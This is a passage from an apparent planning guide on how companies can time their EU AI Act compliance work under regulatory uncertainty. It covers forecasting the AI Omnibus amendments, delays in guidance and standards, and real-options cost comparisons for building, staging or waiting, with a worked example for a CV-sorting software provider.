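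A past base rate is a useful benchmark for forecasts. Forecasting 60% for all fifteen rules in the table would have scored 0.24 on average, hardly better than forecasting 50% each time, even though exactly 60% of the dates moved. A forecaster who waited for the Commission's proposals, and gave 90% to rules with one and 10% to rules without, would have scored 0.01. But those proposals usually came less than six months before the deadline, after most companies had spent much of their compliance budget.

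## Estimate how the text and the guidance will change

A company can forecast a rule's start date correctly and still prepare for the wrong requirements. In November 2025, a reader of the Commission's AI Omnibus proposal could see that the high-risk duties for CV-sorting software would start no later than December 2027, which is now the date in the law. The same reader would have expected companies to no longer have to support their staff's AI literacy or register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. Legislators kept both duties in a lighter form.

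Besides the date, a planner has to estimate whether a duty will become lighter or heavier, what the final text will require, and when the documents that explain it will be published.

### From the proposal to the law

The table follows nine provisions from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), through the positions that the Council adopted on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, to the final text in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The first six are the best-known changes. The table includes the last three, which attracted less attention, because a list of only disputed provisions would make any proposal look unreliable.

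| Provision | Commission's proposal | Negotiating positions | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready; December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Both: fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | The same fixed dates |
| AI literacy of staff | Governments and the Commission encourage companies | Council: as proposed. Parliament: companies must support it | Companies must support it |
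| Registering systems judged not high-risk | Abolish | Both: keep, with fewer fields | Kept, with fewer fields |
| Extra time to mark content from older systems | Six months | Council: six months. Parliament: three | Four months |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images | None | Both: add a ban | Added |
| AI in products that have their own safety law | No change to the list of laws | Council: no change. Parliament: move all twelve laws out of the Act's direct scope | Only machinery moved |
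| Using sensitive data to detect bias | Where "necessary" | Both: where "strictly necessary" | Where "strictly necessary" |
| Simplified paperwork for companies slightly above the small-business limit | Yes | Both: yes | Yes |
| Exemption for older high-risk systems, by type and model | Yes | Both: yes | Yes |

The start dates changed least in practice. Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that enough support was ready, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 1 September 2027. Without any confirmation, they would have started on 2 December 2027. Legislators dropped the mechanism and kept the last possible dates. Members of Parliament wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

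The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. About half of that, €222.75 million, came from lifting the literacy duty, according to Niestadt's longer briefing for the European Parliament. Legislators rewrote that change, even though the Commission had called its amendments "technical in nature" and skipped an impact assessment. A planner should therefore not assume that a text described as technical will pass unchanged.

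### How a reader would have scored

The proposal matched the final text on two of the nine provisions, the simplified paperwork and the exemption for older systems, and partly matched it on the start dates. It correctly indicated the direction of change for seven provisions, all except the new ban and the move of machinery.

| Documents available | Date | Content right | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
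| The proposal | 19 November 2025 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Both negotiating positions | 26 March 2026 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The Council's and Parliament's positions were a much better guide. They agreed on six of the nine provisions, and all six became law in that form. With Laplace's correction, six out of six gives an 88% chance that a point both institutions support will survive the talks. On the other three, the law matched one of the positions or fell between them. This is the record of a single law, and choosing other provisions would change the scores slightly.

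A planner can treat Parliament's and the Council's conflicting positions as the ends of a range but should not assume that negotiators will settle in the middle. For marking, Parliament's date was 2 November 2026 and the Council's was 2 February 2027. The law has 2 December 2026, 16 days before the midpoint. Negotiators took Parliament's version on literacy almost word for word, but they moved only one of the twelve product laws that Parliament asked to move.

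When the Commission proposes to abolish a duty, it is safer to forecast that the duty will be lightened instead. That happened both times in the table, though two cases are limited evidence. The Council's changes to the data omnibus fit this pattern, since it rejected the narrower definition of personal data and kept the ePrivacy Directive.

### Earlier clues about the content

By 26 March only 129 days remained before the old deadline, so a company would have wanted an earlier sign of the likely changes. The best was the joint opinion that the EU's data protection authorities published on 20 January. They opposed abolishing registration and the change to the literacy duty, and wanted strict limits on using sensitive data to detect bias. Legislators moved at least partly towards their position on all three. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted in March that the Council's position reflected some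 of the authorities' concerns.

Other groups' requests were a weaker guide:

- CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for the two fixed dates that later became law. It also asked for another six months to mark content, and legislators shortened the period instead.
- Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms operators, wanted the high-risk duties to start a year after the standards were in place. SME United, for small businesses, also wanted to tie the dates to the standards. Neither institution agreed.
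- Several business organisations asked in a joint statement on 12 March for product-safety laws to cover AI in regulated products. They got this for machinery.
- The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, supported tying the dates to the standards, five days after the Council had chosen fixed dates. It also wanted providers to register or notify the systems they judged not to be high-risk, and on that point it was on the winning side.

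The data protection authorities probably did better because they objected to particular deletions and had allies in Parliament, while the industry groups asked for more than the Commission had offered. One opinion on one law cannot establish a general rule, but such a document takes little effort to check.

### Reading the drafts

Several public documents can help organisations follow changes to a text. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) marks the proposed additions and deletions in colour in the text of the Act, so a company can see how each change would affect its existing duties. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) sets out the proposal, the Council's position and the committees' report on a single page.

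The negotiators' table, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is more precise but easier to misread. Some copies have lost the strike-through that marks deleted words, so old and new text run together. One cell gives the marking deadline as "2 February 2027December 2026". Niestadt's page shows that the Council wanted fixed dates for high-risk systems, but a reader of such a copy could conclude that it wanted a moving date, because the deleted sentences about a Commission decision still appear in its column.

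An organisation that understood both positions perfectly would still have missed some of the law. In the negotiators' table, the clause that eases the Act's requirements for products whose own safety law gives equal protection appears only in the column for the draft agreement, as does the reworded definition of a safety component. The equal-protection clause seems to be a compromise between Parliament, which wanted to move all the product laws, and the Council, which wanted to move none. Makers of medical devices, toys and lifts could have foreseen some relief, but not what form it would take.

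### Statistical models of amendments

Computer scientists have tried to predict amendments from data. Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran, in *War of Words* (2020), collected 450,000 amendments that members of the European Parliament had proposed over about ten years. Their model estimates how influential each member is and how strongly each law resists change. In simplified form, the chance that an amendment with no rival succeeds is

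e^s / (e^s + e^d)

where s is the member's influence and d is the law's resistance. If s is 0 and d is 1, the chance is 27%. If an equally influential member proposes a different change to the same passage, the rival adds another e^0, or 1, to the bottom of the fraction, and the chance falls to 21%. The model predicted the fate of amendments better than the simpler methods the researchers compared it with. In *War of Words II* (2021), Kristof, Suresh, Grossglauser and Thiran added facts about the members and the laws, as well as the wording of the amendments, and reported that the combination predicted accurately.

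These papers are now of historical interest, and they cover less than a company needs to know. They predict which amendments parliamentary committees adopt, but they do not model the Council or the final talks, where negotiators settled the three disputed provisions in the table above. Parliament's plan to move twelve product laws would count as a success in such a model, yet eleven of the twelve stayed where they were.

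John Nay's *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (2017) tested whether a bill's wording helps predict whether the US Congress will pass it into law. Of nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, only 2,513 became law, so always predicting failure would have been right 96% of the time. When a bill was new, context such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party predicted the outcome better than the text did, but the text of the latest version predicted it better than context. Combining the two always worked best. The AI Omnibus loosely fits this pattern, since its first text was a poor guide to the final content and later drafts were a good one.

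Language models can now make such forecasts without special training data. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched the news and answered questions from forecasting platforms. Its average Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd of human forecasters (lower is better). Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap is probably out of date. But the questions had yes-or-no answers, which are much easier to predict than the wording of a compromise.

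A planner can turn the wording into yes-or-no questions, such as "Will companies still have a literacy duty?", and ask a model for a probability on each. The data omnibus is a better test of this method than the AI Omnibus, because a model whose training data runs past the summer of 2026 may have been trained on the AI Omnibus result. Parliament has not settled its position on the data omnibus, so a company can record a model's answers now and later compare their accuracy with the forecasts of someone who just reads the two positions.

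### When guidance arrives

Guidance is easier to forecast than changes to the wording of the rules, because it is nearly always late. The table covers six documents that had due dates in the original AI Act, the Commission's request for standards or its published timetable.

| Document | Promised for | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmonised standard for high-risk systems | 30 April 2025, later 31 August 2025 | Published in October 2026 | 17 months after the first deadline |
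| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 | 69 days |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | Draft in September; final text still in preparation on 19 November 2025 | More than 109 days |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Commission missed the date | Late |
| Template for monitoring systems after sale | 2 February 2026 | Legislators made it voluntary and set a new date, 2 September 2027 | At least 19 months |
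| Code on marking AI-generated content | May or June 2026 | Companies had signed it by August 2026 | About a month at most |

At least half of the six were more than three months late, so the median delay is about three months or longer. The Commission published its guidelines on the first bans and on the definition of an AI system on 4 and 6 February 2025, only days after the rules began to apply. The Act set no separate deadline for these guidelines, but counting them as a few days late would still leave the median above two months.

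The standards have the worst record of meeting deadlines. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for ten areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline and an extended one, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The first standard met that target, but most were still unfinished when it was published. After a standard is published, the Commission must still cite it in the Official Journal.

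Most documents that arrive late are first published as drafts. The code for general-purpose models went through three drafts before the final version, and companies could read the draft guidance on incidents months before any final text. GDPR guidelines also tended to appear first as drafts. A company can learn from a draft which questions the final text will cover, though not always what the answers will be.

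The Commission also has a backlog of guidelines to finish. Its November 2025 proposal listed twelve sets in preparation, on subjects from quality management to the overlap with data protection law. The transparency guidelines, one of the twelve, took another eight months. The classification guidelines are overdue, and at Parliament's request, legislators left Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish them, out of the AI Omnibus's postponement.

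### How much time to add

Based on these delays, organisations can add three months to any date the Commission promises for guidelines or a code, and a year and a half to any date for a standard that has no public draft yet. The three months are a middle estimate, so roughly half of the documents will arrive even later. For delegated acts, organisations can add the three to six months that Parliament and the Council have to object.

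The AI Omnibus contains three new promises, and the rule gives these results:

| Document | Promised for | Likely date | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and voluntary template for monitoring after sale | 2 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
| Guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety laws | 1 August 2027 | 1 November 2027 | 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
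| Delegated acts on requirements that product laws already cover | 2 August 2027 | February to May 2028 | 2 August 2028 for Annex I |

A medical device maker would probably have the guidelines nine months before its duties start. The delegated acts could come as little as three months before, which is not much time to remove a requirement from a product file it has already written.

It is harder to predict when the standards will be published. If the unfinished ones miss the end of 2026 by as much as the first one missed its original deadline, they will appear around May 2028, almost six months after the duties for Annex III systems begin. That estimate is pessimistic, since drafting is much further along than it was in 2025. But half that delay would still push publication to autumn 2027, leaving organisations only weeks or months to use the standards before the duties begin.

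The seller of CV-sorting software will probably get the monitoring template only on the day its duties begin, so it should assume that it will have to design its monitoring without the template.

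## Decide what to build now and what to leave until later

The seller of CV-sorting software can start monitoring and other jobs now or leave them until the rules are settled. An amendment can make early spending worthless, while late work costs more in overtime and consultants and may not be finished in time. Economists treat such decisions as investments under uncertainty, and a company can use their methods to compare the two risks in euros.

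### What waiting is worth

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory of real options in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A financial option is a right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, with no duty to do so. A company that could build a factory has a similar right, which it can keep until next year or use up by building today. The theory applies to spending that the company cannot recover, when the outcome is uncertain and the decision can wait. The expected profit then has to exceed the value of the chance to learn more first, because the company gives up that chance by building.

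*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a power plant that expects $150 million in future profits. Under a new pollution rule, which the Supreme Court has a 50% chance of upholding, the owner would have to spend $200 million on equipment to keep the plant open. If the owner must decide whether to close the plant before the ruling, it keeps it open, because it expects to earn $150 million minus half of $200 million, or $50 million. If it can decide afterwards, it closes the plant if the Court upholds the rule and earns $150 million if the Court strikes it down, for an average of $75 million. Hearing the ruling first is therefore worth $25 million.

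The benefit of waiting depends partly on what policymakers promise. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) models a government that wants a company to invest early. The company pays 6 to invest and gains 1 in each of two periods, or only in the second if it waits. It also receives a subsidy at the end. Good and bad times are equally likely, and each unit of subsidy costs the government twice as much in bad times. The cheapest promise that lets an early investor break even is a subsidy of 8 in good times and nothing in bad ones. But a company that waits and invests only if times are good then expects to gain 0.5 × (8 + 1 − 6), or 1.5. If the government promises 5 in good times and 3 in bad ones, the average subsidy is still 4, but waiting gains the company nothing. A law whose date and content may both change resembles the first promise, because it rewards companies that wait to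 see what happens.

A provider loses little by delaying paperwork that depends on the exact wording of the rules, whereas a company that builds a factory a year late loses a year of profit. The provider can wait until its decision date, the last day on which it can start and still finish by the application date, and may learn more about the rules in the meantime. On that day, it has to choose between starting the work and waiting longer.

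### Which work keeps its value

A company can sort its work by how much each task depends on the exact wording of the rule. Reusable work keeps its value under any likely version of the rule. The company must redo text-specific work if the wording, the standard or the template changes.

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits them into 87 requirements, each classified by four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering. The raters found that 27 address a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data, 40 call for a process and 20 call for a document. The paper's count by article is a useful starting point, but it does not cover which work would survive an amendment, so the last column below adds that judgement.

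| Work | Article | Requirements | Of which call for a document | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | 18 | 0 | Reusable |
| Data quality | 10 | 19 | 1 | Reusable |
| Technical documentation | 11 | 6 | 3 | Text-specific |
| Logging | 12 | 8 | 1 | Reusable |
| Instructions for deployers | 13 | 16 | 14 | Text-specific |
| Human oversight | 14 | 12 | 0 | Reusable |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | 15 | 8 | 1 | Reusable, except the pass marks |

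By this sorting, 65 of the 87 requirements call mostly for reusable work. Their share of the total effort could be much larger or smaller than that count suggests, since one requirement may take an afternoon and another a year.

The system inventory comes before all of these, because a company cannot classify or test a system it does not know it has. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) likewise advise providers of AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision, to start by listing every outside action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For a recruitment agent, the list would include rejection emails and interview invitations, and the company could reuse it for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

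Risk records are reusable because the 18 requirements on risk management all concern process and closely follow standards such as ISO 31000, which apply well beyond AI. Under any version of the law, a provider will have to write down what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what it did about it.

Logging is worth starting early because nobody can recreate a missing log. If the CV tool does not record in 2026 which version ranked which applicant, the organisation cannot recover that information in 2027. The same goes for notes on where the training data came from and why the team left some of it out.

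Eleven of the 19 data requirements address AI risks directly, including wrong labels and data that do not represent the people concerned. A model for ranking job applicants that was trained mostly on men's CVs would be a poor product, and could break discrimination law even without the AI Act. One step, using sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias, does depend on the Act's wording. Providers may do this only where "strictly necessary", a condition that the Commission tried to loosen, so a company should be able to change that step without rebuilding the rest.

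Human oversight mostly requires changes to the product. A recruiter must be able to understand the ranking, override it and stop the tool, and must know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Developers need months to make these changes, and none of them depends on a template.

Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, found the same overlap between the AI Act and two voluntary schemes, the US standards agency NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Dhiman calls the Act's high-risk demands "stable in kind but volatile in timing" and groups the shared content into eight domains. Dhiman proposes that a company keep one register of controls, each linked to the articles it serves. If legislators rewrite an article, the company edits the link and usually keeps the control. Nobody has yet tested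 this approach in real companies over time. Dhiman also warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a particular system meets the AI Act.

The conformity file is the clearest case of work that depends on the exact text of the rules. It contains the technical documentation and the results of the pre-sale assessment. It also refers to article numbers, the standards the company followed and one version of the product, so a change to any of these makes part of the file out of date.

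A quality management system, a provider's written procedures for controlling design, testing and changes, depends on the wording of a particular standard once a company builds it to that standard. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, only the draft standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Six other main drafts were still confidential and open to revision. The amount a company must build can change too. The Commission proposed to let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified system that the Act had reserved for the very smallest, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. A company with 60 employees that had built the full version in 2025 might have built more than it needed.

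Some jobs include work that can be done now and work that should wait. To monitor its product after sale, the CV company needs a way to collect results from its customers and a way to notice if the tool starts rejecting older applicants more often. It can build both now and write the plan describing them when the template arrives.

### A worked example

A company rarely needs a calculation to justify reusable work, but it does need one for text-specific work. In this example, which uses invented figures, the CV company expects its text-specific work to cost €240,000, and p is the probability that legislators both amend and postpone the rule. If they do, a company that has already finished must redo half the work, for €120,000.

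If the company waits and the date does not change, it has to hurry, which adds €60,000 for overtime and consultants. There is also a 12% chance that it finishes late and loses €800,000 in sales, an expected loss of €96,000. The total expected cost is €156,000.

It can also do the work in stages, spending €40,000 now to decide how to structure the file, who will write each part and which tests will supply the evidence, and writing the file later. This halves the cost of rushing and finishing late to €78,000, and an amendment would waste only €10,000 of the design work.

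Since every option includes the basic €240,000, only the extra costs matter. In thousands of euros, they are:

- Build now: 120p
- Stage the work: 10p + 78(1 − p)
- Wait: 156(1 − p)

| Chance of amendment and postponement (p) | Build now | Stage | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 71 | 140 |
| 35% | 42 | 54 | 101 |
| 50% | 60 | 44 | 78 |
| 90% | 108 | 17 | 16 |

Building now is cheapest when p is below 0.41, staging when it is between 0.41 and 0.89, and waiting when it is above 0.89. Building now and staging cost the same when 120p = 10p + 78(1 − p), so p = 78/188, or 0.41. Staging and waiting cost the same when 10p = 78(1 − p), so p = 78/88, or 0.89.

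The forecast in this report is a 35% chance that the December 2027 date moves. That includes a postponement that leaves the text unchanged, so p is lower than 35%, and on these figures the company should build. If the Commission proposed a new date together with new duties, p might rise to 90%. Waiting would then be cheapest, but a company that had chosen to stage the work would spend only about €1,000 more.

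Other inputs move the thresholds a long way:

| Change to the example | Build now if p is below | Wait if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| An amendment spoils a quarter of the work, not half | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| An amendment spoils all of it | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Waiting costs only the €60,000 for hurrying | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Waiting costs twice as much, €312,000 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Early design saves a quarter of the cost of waiting, not half | 0.52 | 0.80 |
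| New standards force €30,000 of rework even if the date holds | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The last row is the most realistic for the AI Act. Most of the standards are unfinished, so a company that completes its file in spring 2027 will probably have to revise parts of it even if legislators change nothing. With a threshold of 0.30 and a p somewhat below 0.35, building and staging cost about the same. Staging is the better choice for the quality management system and the parts of the file that cite standards, because a company cannot build to a standard it has not seen. The company can write the rest from the articles of the Act, which legislators have already adopted.

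The cost of lateness has a large effect and is hard to estimate. A provider with a few EU customers might lose little by leaving the market for three months. But if its largest customer is a European bank that will not use a non-compliant tool, it could lose far more than the example assumes. At 35%, waiting is the most expensive option in every row of the table except the one where lateness costs only €60,000.

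### When the date moves but the text does not

Postponement alone does much less damage to a company that built early. All its work is still good, and it has only paid sooner than necessary. If money costs the company 8% a year, a one-year postponement costs it about €19,000 on the full €240,000, or €3,000 on the €40,000 of design. If q is the probability of a postponement without an amendment, the extra costs become:

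- Build now: 120p + 19q
- Stage the work: 10p + 3q + 78(1 − p − q)
- Wait: 156(1 − p − q)

Suppose the 35% consists of a 20% chance that legislators amend and postpone the rule and a 15% chance that they only postpone it. Building now then costs an extra €27,000, staging €53,000 and waiting €101,000. If legislators could postpone the rule but not amend it, building now would be cheapest up to an 83% probability of postponement.

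The AI Omnibus came close to this case. But the calculation leaves out upkeep. A company that retrains its model every few months must keep revising the file, and a year of revisions can cost more than the interest.

Legislators can also amend a duty without changing its date, as they did with AI literacy. If that happened in the example, a company that built early would pay €120,000 to redo the work, one that waited would pay €156,000 to meet the new text in a hurry, and one that staged the work would pay €88,000.

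### What compliance costs

Published estimates of the cost of the AI Act differ so widely that a company should get its own quotes. The Commission put the maximum cost for a company at €10,000 in the impact assessment for its original proposal, according to Niestadt's European Parliament briefing. In November 2025, the Commission conceded that several costs in that assessment could be higher.

Two think tanks published much larger figures in 2021. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, which generally favours light regulation of technology, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a company with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the Commission's estimates, objected that Mueller had applied the costs to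 all AI, when only about 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. They still estimated that a company with no quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Both sets of estimates are for the 2021 proposal, not the final law.

Forecasts of what a rule will cost can be too low or too high. The official estimate for MiFID II was probably several times too low. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a 2012 rule on toxic emissions from power plants would cost $9.6 billion, which was likely much too high, as Reilly (2021) reported in *How EPA's power plant rule dodged industry 'fear-spreading'*.

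The Commission also estimated that delaying the high-risk duties would save companies €68 million to €204 million. Its estimate of €429.5 million a year in savings from all its AI Act changes depends on the highest figure for the delay, since €204 million, the €222.75 million for literacy and €2.5 million for slightly larger companies add up to €429.25 million. With the lowest figure, the total would be about €293 million. The savings from the delay end when the duties begin, and the estimate covers only administrative costs, not the harm to job applicants or borrowers whom the rules would have protected sooner.

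### How companies respond to uncertain rules

Most of the evidence comes from the energy industry, where companies make large investments that depend on government policy.

Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied American state laws that require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Some of these states had earlier restructured their electricity industry and then repealed the reform, which Fabrizio treated as a sign of unstable policy. The slides for an earlier version, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), show that after a renewables law, new capacity rose by a raw figure of 176 megawatts a year in states without a repeal and 63 megawatts in states with one. Once Fabrizio allowed for differences such as electricity prices and politics, the law had no statistically significant effect in states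 with a repeal. There are only about fifty states, so the exact gap is uncertain. But companies apparently trusted a renewables law less where the state had repealed its earlier reform, and EU companies may likewise trust the December 2027 date less because legislators moved the previous one.

Companies can also misjudge which rules will survive. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied the same 2012 rule on toxic emissions, which most plants had to meet by 2016. They inferred what owners believed by comparing plant closures in states that already had settled rules of their own with closures in states where only the contested federal rule applied. They estimate that owners put the chance of enforcement at 100% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and almost 100% in 2015. The Supreme Court sent the rule back to the EPA in 2015 for a better justification but left it in force, and plants had to comply. The economists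 estimate that a firm decision in 2012 would have been worth $1.39 billion to the owners, but would have added between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion in pollution damage, partly because fewer plants would have closed.

Waiting to prepare for a rule can raise the cost of complying with it. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared power plants in states where a legal challenge made it doubtful that an emissions rule would apply with plants in states where this was less doubtful. Plants less likely to face the rule cut their pollution by 13% less, and their owners bought less of the expensive cleaning equipment. Many bought it after the court upheld the rule. Dorsey estimates that these delays added $124 million to compliance costs.

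Companies may sharply cut investment that depends on a policy when they lose trust in the government. After a court ruling cast doubt on the German government's climate commitments, the green share of companies' capital spending fell from 16% to 10.4%, according to Frankfurt School (2026). Companies could still raise money and kept investing in other things, which suggests that they doubted the policy. But other changes in the economy may explain part of the fall, since the figures only compare spending before and after one event. Two larger economic studies support the general pattern. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) found that uncertainty cut investment and research more in companies with greater exposure to climate change. Dolls, Link and colleagues found that companies that believe in climate policy are far more willing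 to invest, and that this difference is larger than the full effect of the carbon price.

Even so, many companies do not wait. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) studied companies covering 80% of German power generation when the future of the EU's carbon market was unclear. It found that they did not necessarily postpone investments. Those that went ahead wanted to secure resources that would give them an edge over competitors, use assets they already had, or relieve social and political pressure. These motives can also apply to AI compliance. A medical device maker may want to book one of the few qualified notified bodies before its rivals do, a bank can add AI checks to the controls it already applies to its credit models, and a large customer may demand evidence of testing years before the law requires it. Because the research is a case study, it does not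 show how often companies act early.

A German survey suggests that large companies are more likely to postpone investment because of energy policy. In 2017, 9.1% of companies told the research institute IW Köln that they had done so, compared with 36.2% of those with a turnover above €50 million (Clean Energy Wire, *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies' investments in Germany*, 2017).

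Uncertainty can even speed up investment. In *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper on renewable energy subsidies, investors go ahead sooner when a subsidy cut becomes more likely. The AI Act's exemption for systems launched before December 2027 could similarly encourage organisations to launch sooner.

Evidence on AI compliance itself is thin. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported on 6 January that the proposed delay was slowing companies' compliance spending and unsettling the new profession of AI governance. The report came seven weeks after the proposal, so it describes a first reaction. The old date was still law, and the Irish law firm William Fry, in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), had advised companies in December to continue their high-risk work because the amendment might not pass. Law firms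 earn money from such work, but a company that stopped in January was relying on the EU's two legislators to agree within seven months.

### Are early movers punished?

Companies that followed this advice and were ready by August 2026 had reason to feel cheated, because rivals that had stopped work got sixteen more months. In a harsher example from climate policy, shares in the steelmaker Salzgitter and the cement company Heidelberg Materials fell heavily after a call to revise or postpone the EU's carbon market, according to the Wuppertal Institute's *EU ETS The Price of Uncertainty*. Both had already invested billions in cleaner production.

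Those investments pay off largely because carbon is expensive, so their value depends on the policy. A conformity file is similar, since nobody needs one without the AI Act. But a log that helps engineers find out why a tool rejected good applicants is useful with or without the law. The objection is therefore much stronger for work that depends on the law's specific text, and a company can limit its exposure by doing that work in stages.

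The loss from finishing early was also smaller than it looks. Suppose the CV company had completed its €240,000 of text-specific work by August 2026. The AI Omnibus changed little in the technical requirements, so most of the file would have stayed valid. The company would have lost €25,600 in interest (sixteen months at 8%), plus the cost of keeping the file up to date, and it could have shown the file to customers in the meantime. The experts in Bertuzzi's report say that early movers gain this kind of advantage, though people who sell compliance advice have a commercial interest in that claim.

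A small provider may still have to postpone some of the work. *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) reports that companies short of funds are less likely than others to invest in pollution control, and that uncertain rules widen this difference. If a start-up has €300,000 in the bank, spending €240,000 on a file could bankrupt it before the duties begin, even where the calculation favours building now. It would do better to spend €40,000 on the design, organise its logs and training data, and raise money for the rest.

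## Write the plan: decision dates, triggers, contracts and records

A company that has decided which work to build, stage or leave still has to set the dates when it will act. The compliance officer needs those dates to run the work, and the board needs them to see whether anyone is behind schedule.

### Work back from the application date

A company can calculate the decision date of each job as follows:

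decision date = application date − lead time − margin

Lead time runs from budget approval to the end of the work, including any wait for outsiders. The margin covers overruns, and a company can estimate it from its past projects. If those projects usually took a fifth longer than planned, nine months of work needs a margin of about two months.

On those figures, the CV-sorting company's decision date for the original deadline of 2 August 2026 was 2 September 2025. At that point it had little information about whether the deadline would move. In June, DLA Piper (2025) had advised companies to follow the published timetable and not to count on a delay. Virkkunen had then promised a decision by late August on whether to postpone, according to IAPP. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November, 78 days after the company's decision date.

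For the new deadline of 2 December 2027, the decision date is 2 January 2027, less than a month away. That does not mean the company must commit its whole €240,000 for text-specific work in January. It can split the nine months into steps:

| Step | Duration | Must start by |
|---|---|---|
| Design the file and choose the tests | 2 months | 2 January 2027 |
| Write the file | 5 months | 2 March 2027 |
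| Assess the product and correct faults | 2 months | 2 August 2027 |
| Margin | 2 months | 2 October 2027 |

The company needs €40,000 for the design in January and can decide about the other €200,000 on 2 March. Providers of recruitment tools assess their own products, but a medical device maker may need a notified body. If so, it might allow 18 months plus a three-month margin, which made 2 November 2026 its decision date for duties starting on 2 August 2028. Its duties start eight months after the CV company's, but it had to begin two months earlier.

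The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286:2026, the standard on quality management, in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The CV company can therefore go ahead with one piece of text-specific work, building its quality management system to that standard.

Before a bank uses a high-risk AI system to score loan applicants, it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and it will have to use the Commission's template. The template is still a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), which is after the CV company's decision date. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) of the Act, so the bank can collect the content under those headings now and fill in the form later.

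### Agree the triggers in advance

A trigger is a public event that changes the plan without a new debate. The board approves the list of triggers once, and the compliance officer has, say, five working days to act on each event. The "minimum file" is the smallest set of documents the company would need to defend selling its product on the old date.

| Event | Start or speed up | Stop or hold |
|---|---|---|
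| Officials hint at a delay or deny one | Nothing | Nothing |
| The decision date arrives with no proposal | The first step of the work | Nothing |
| The Commission proposes a later date | The minimum file | New contracts for text-specific work |
| Parliament and the Council both have positions | Work on duties that both would keep | Work on duties that both would drop |
| Talks fail | Overtime on the minimum file, if the risk justifies the cost | Nothing |
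| Negotiators reach a deal | A new timetable, in draft | Overtime |
| The new law enters into force | New dates in the list of duties, and notices to customers | The minimum file |
| The Commission cites a standard | Work that depends on that standard | Nothing |

Reusable work does not appear in the last column because none of these events is a reason to stop it.

### Replaying the AI Omnibus

On 2 September 2025 the CV company could reasonably have put the chance of a delay at about 45%, slightly above the base rate because of Virkkunen's remark in June. At 45%, building the file straight away and building it in stages would have cost about the same. Staging was the better choice because no harmonised standard existed yet. The company would have started the design then and been writing the file by early November.

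The Commission's proposal on 19 November raised the chance of a delay to about 90%. The company would then have paused the writing and carried on with its logs, training data and oversight features. A pause needs an end date, and the company's two months of margin would have let it stop until 19 January 2026 and still finish on time. But neither Parliament nor the Council had a position by then. Pausing for longer risked missing the deadline, but a delay was likely, and the minimum file would have limited the harm if none came.

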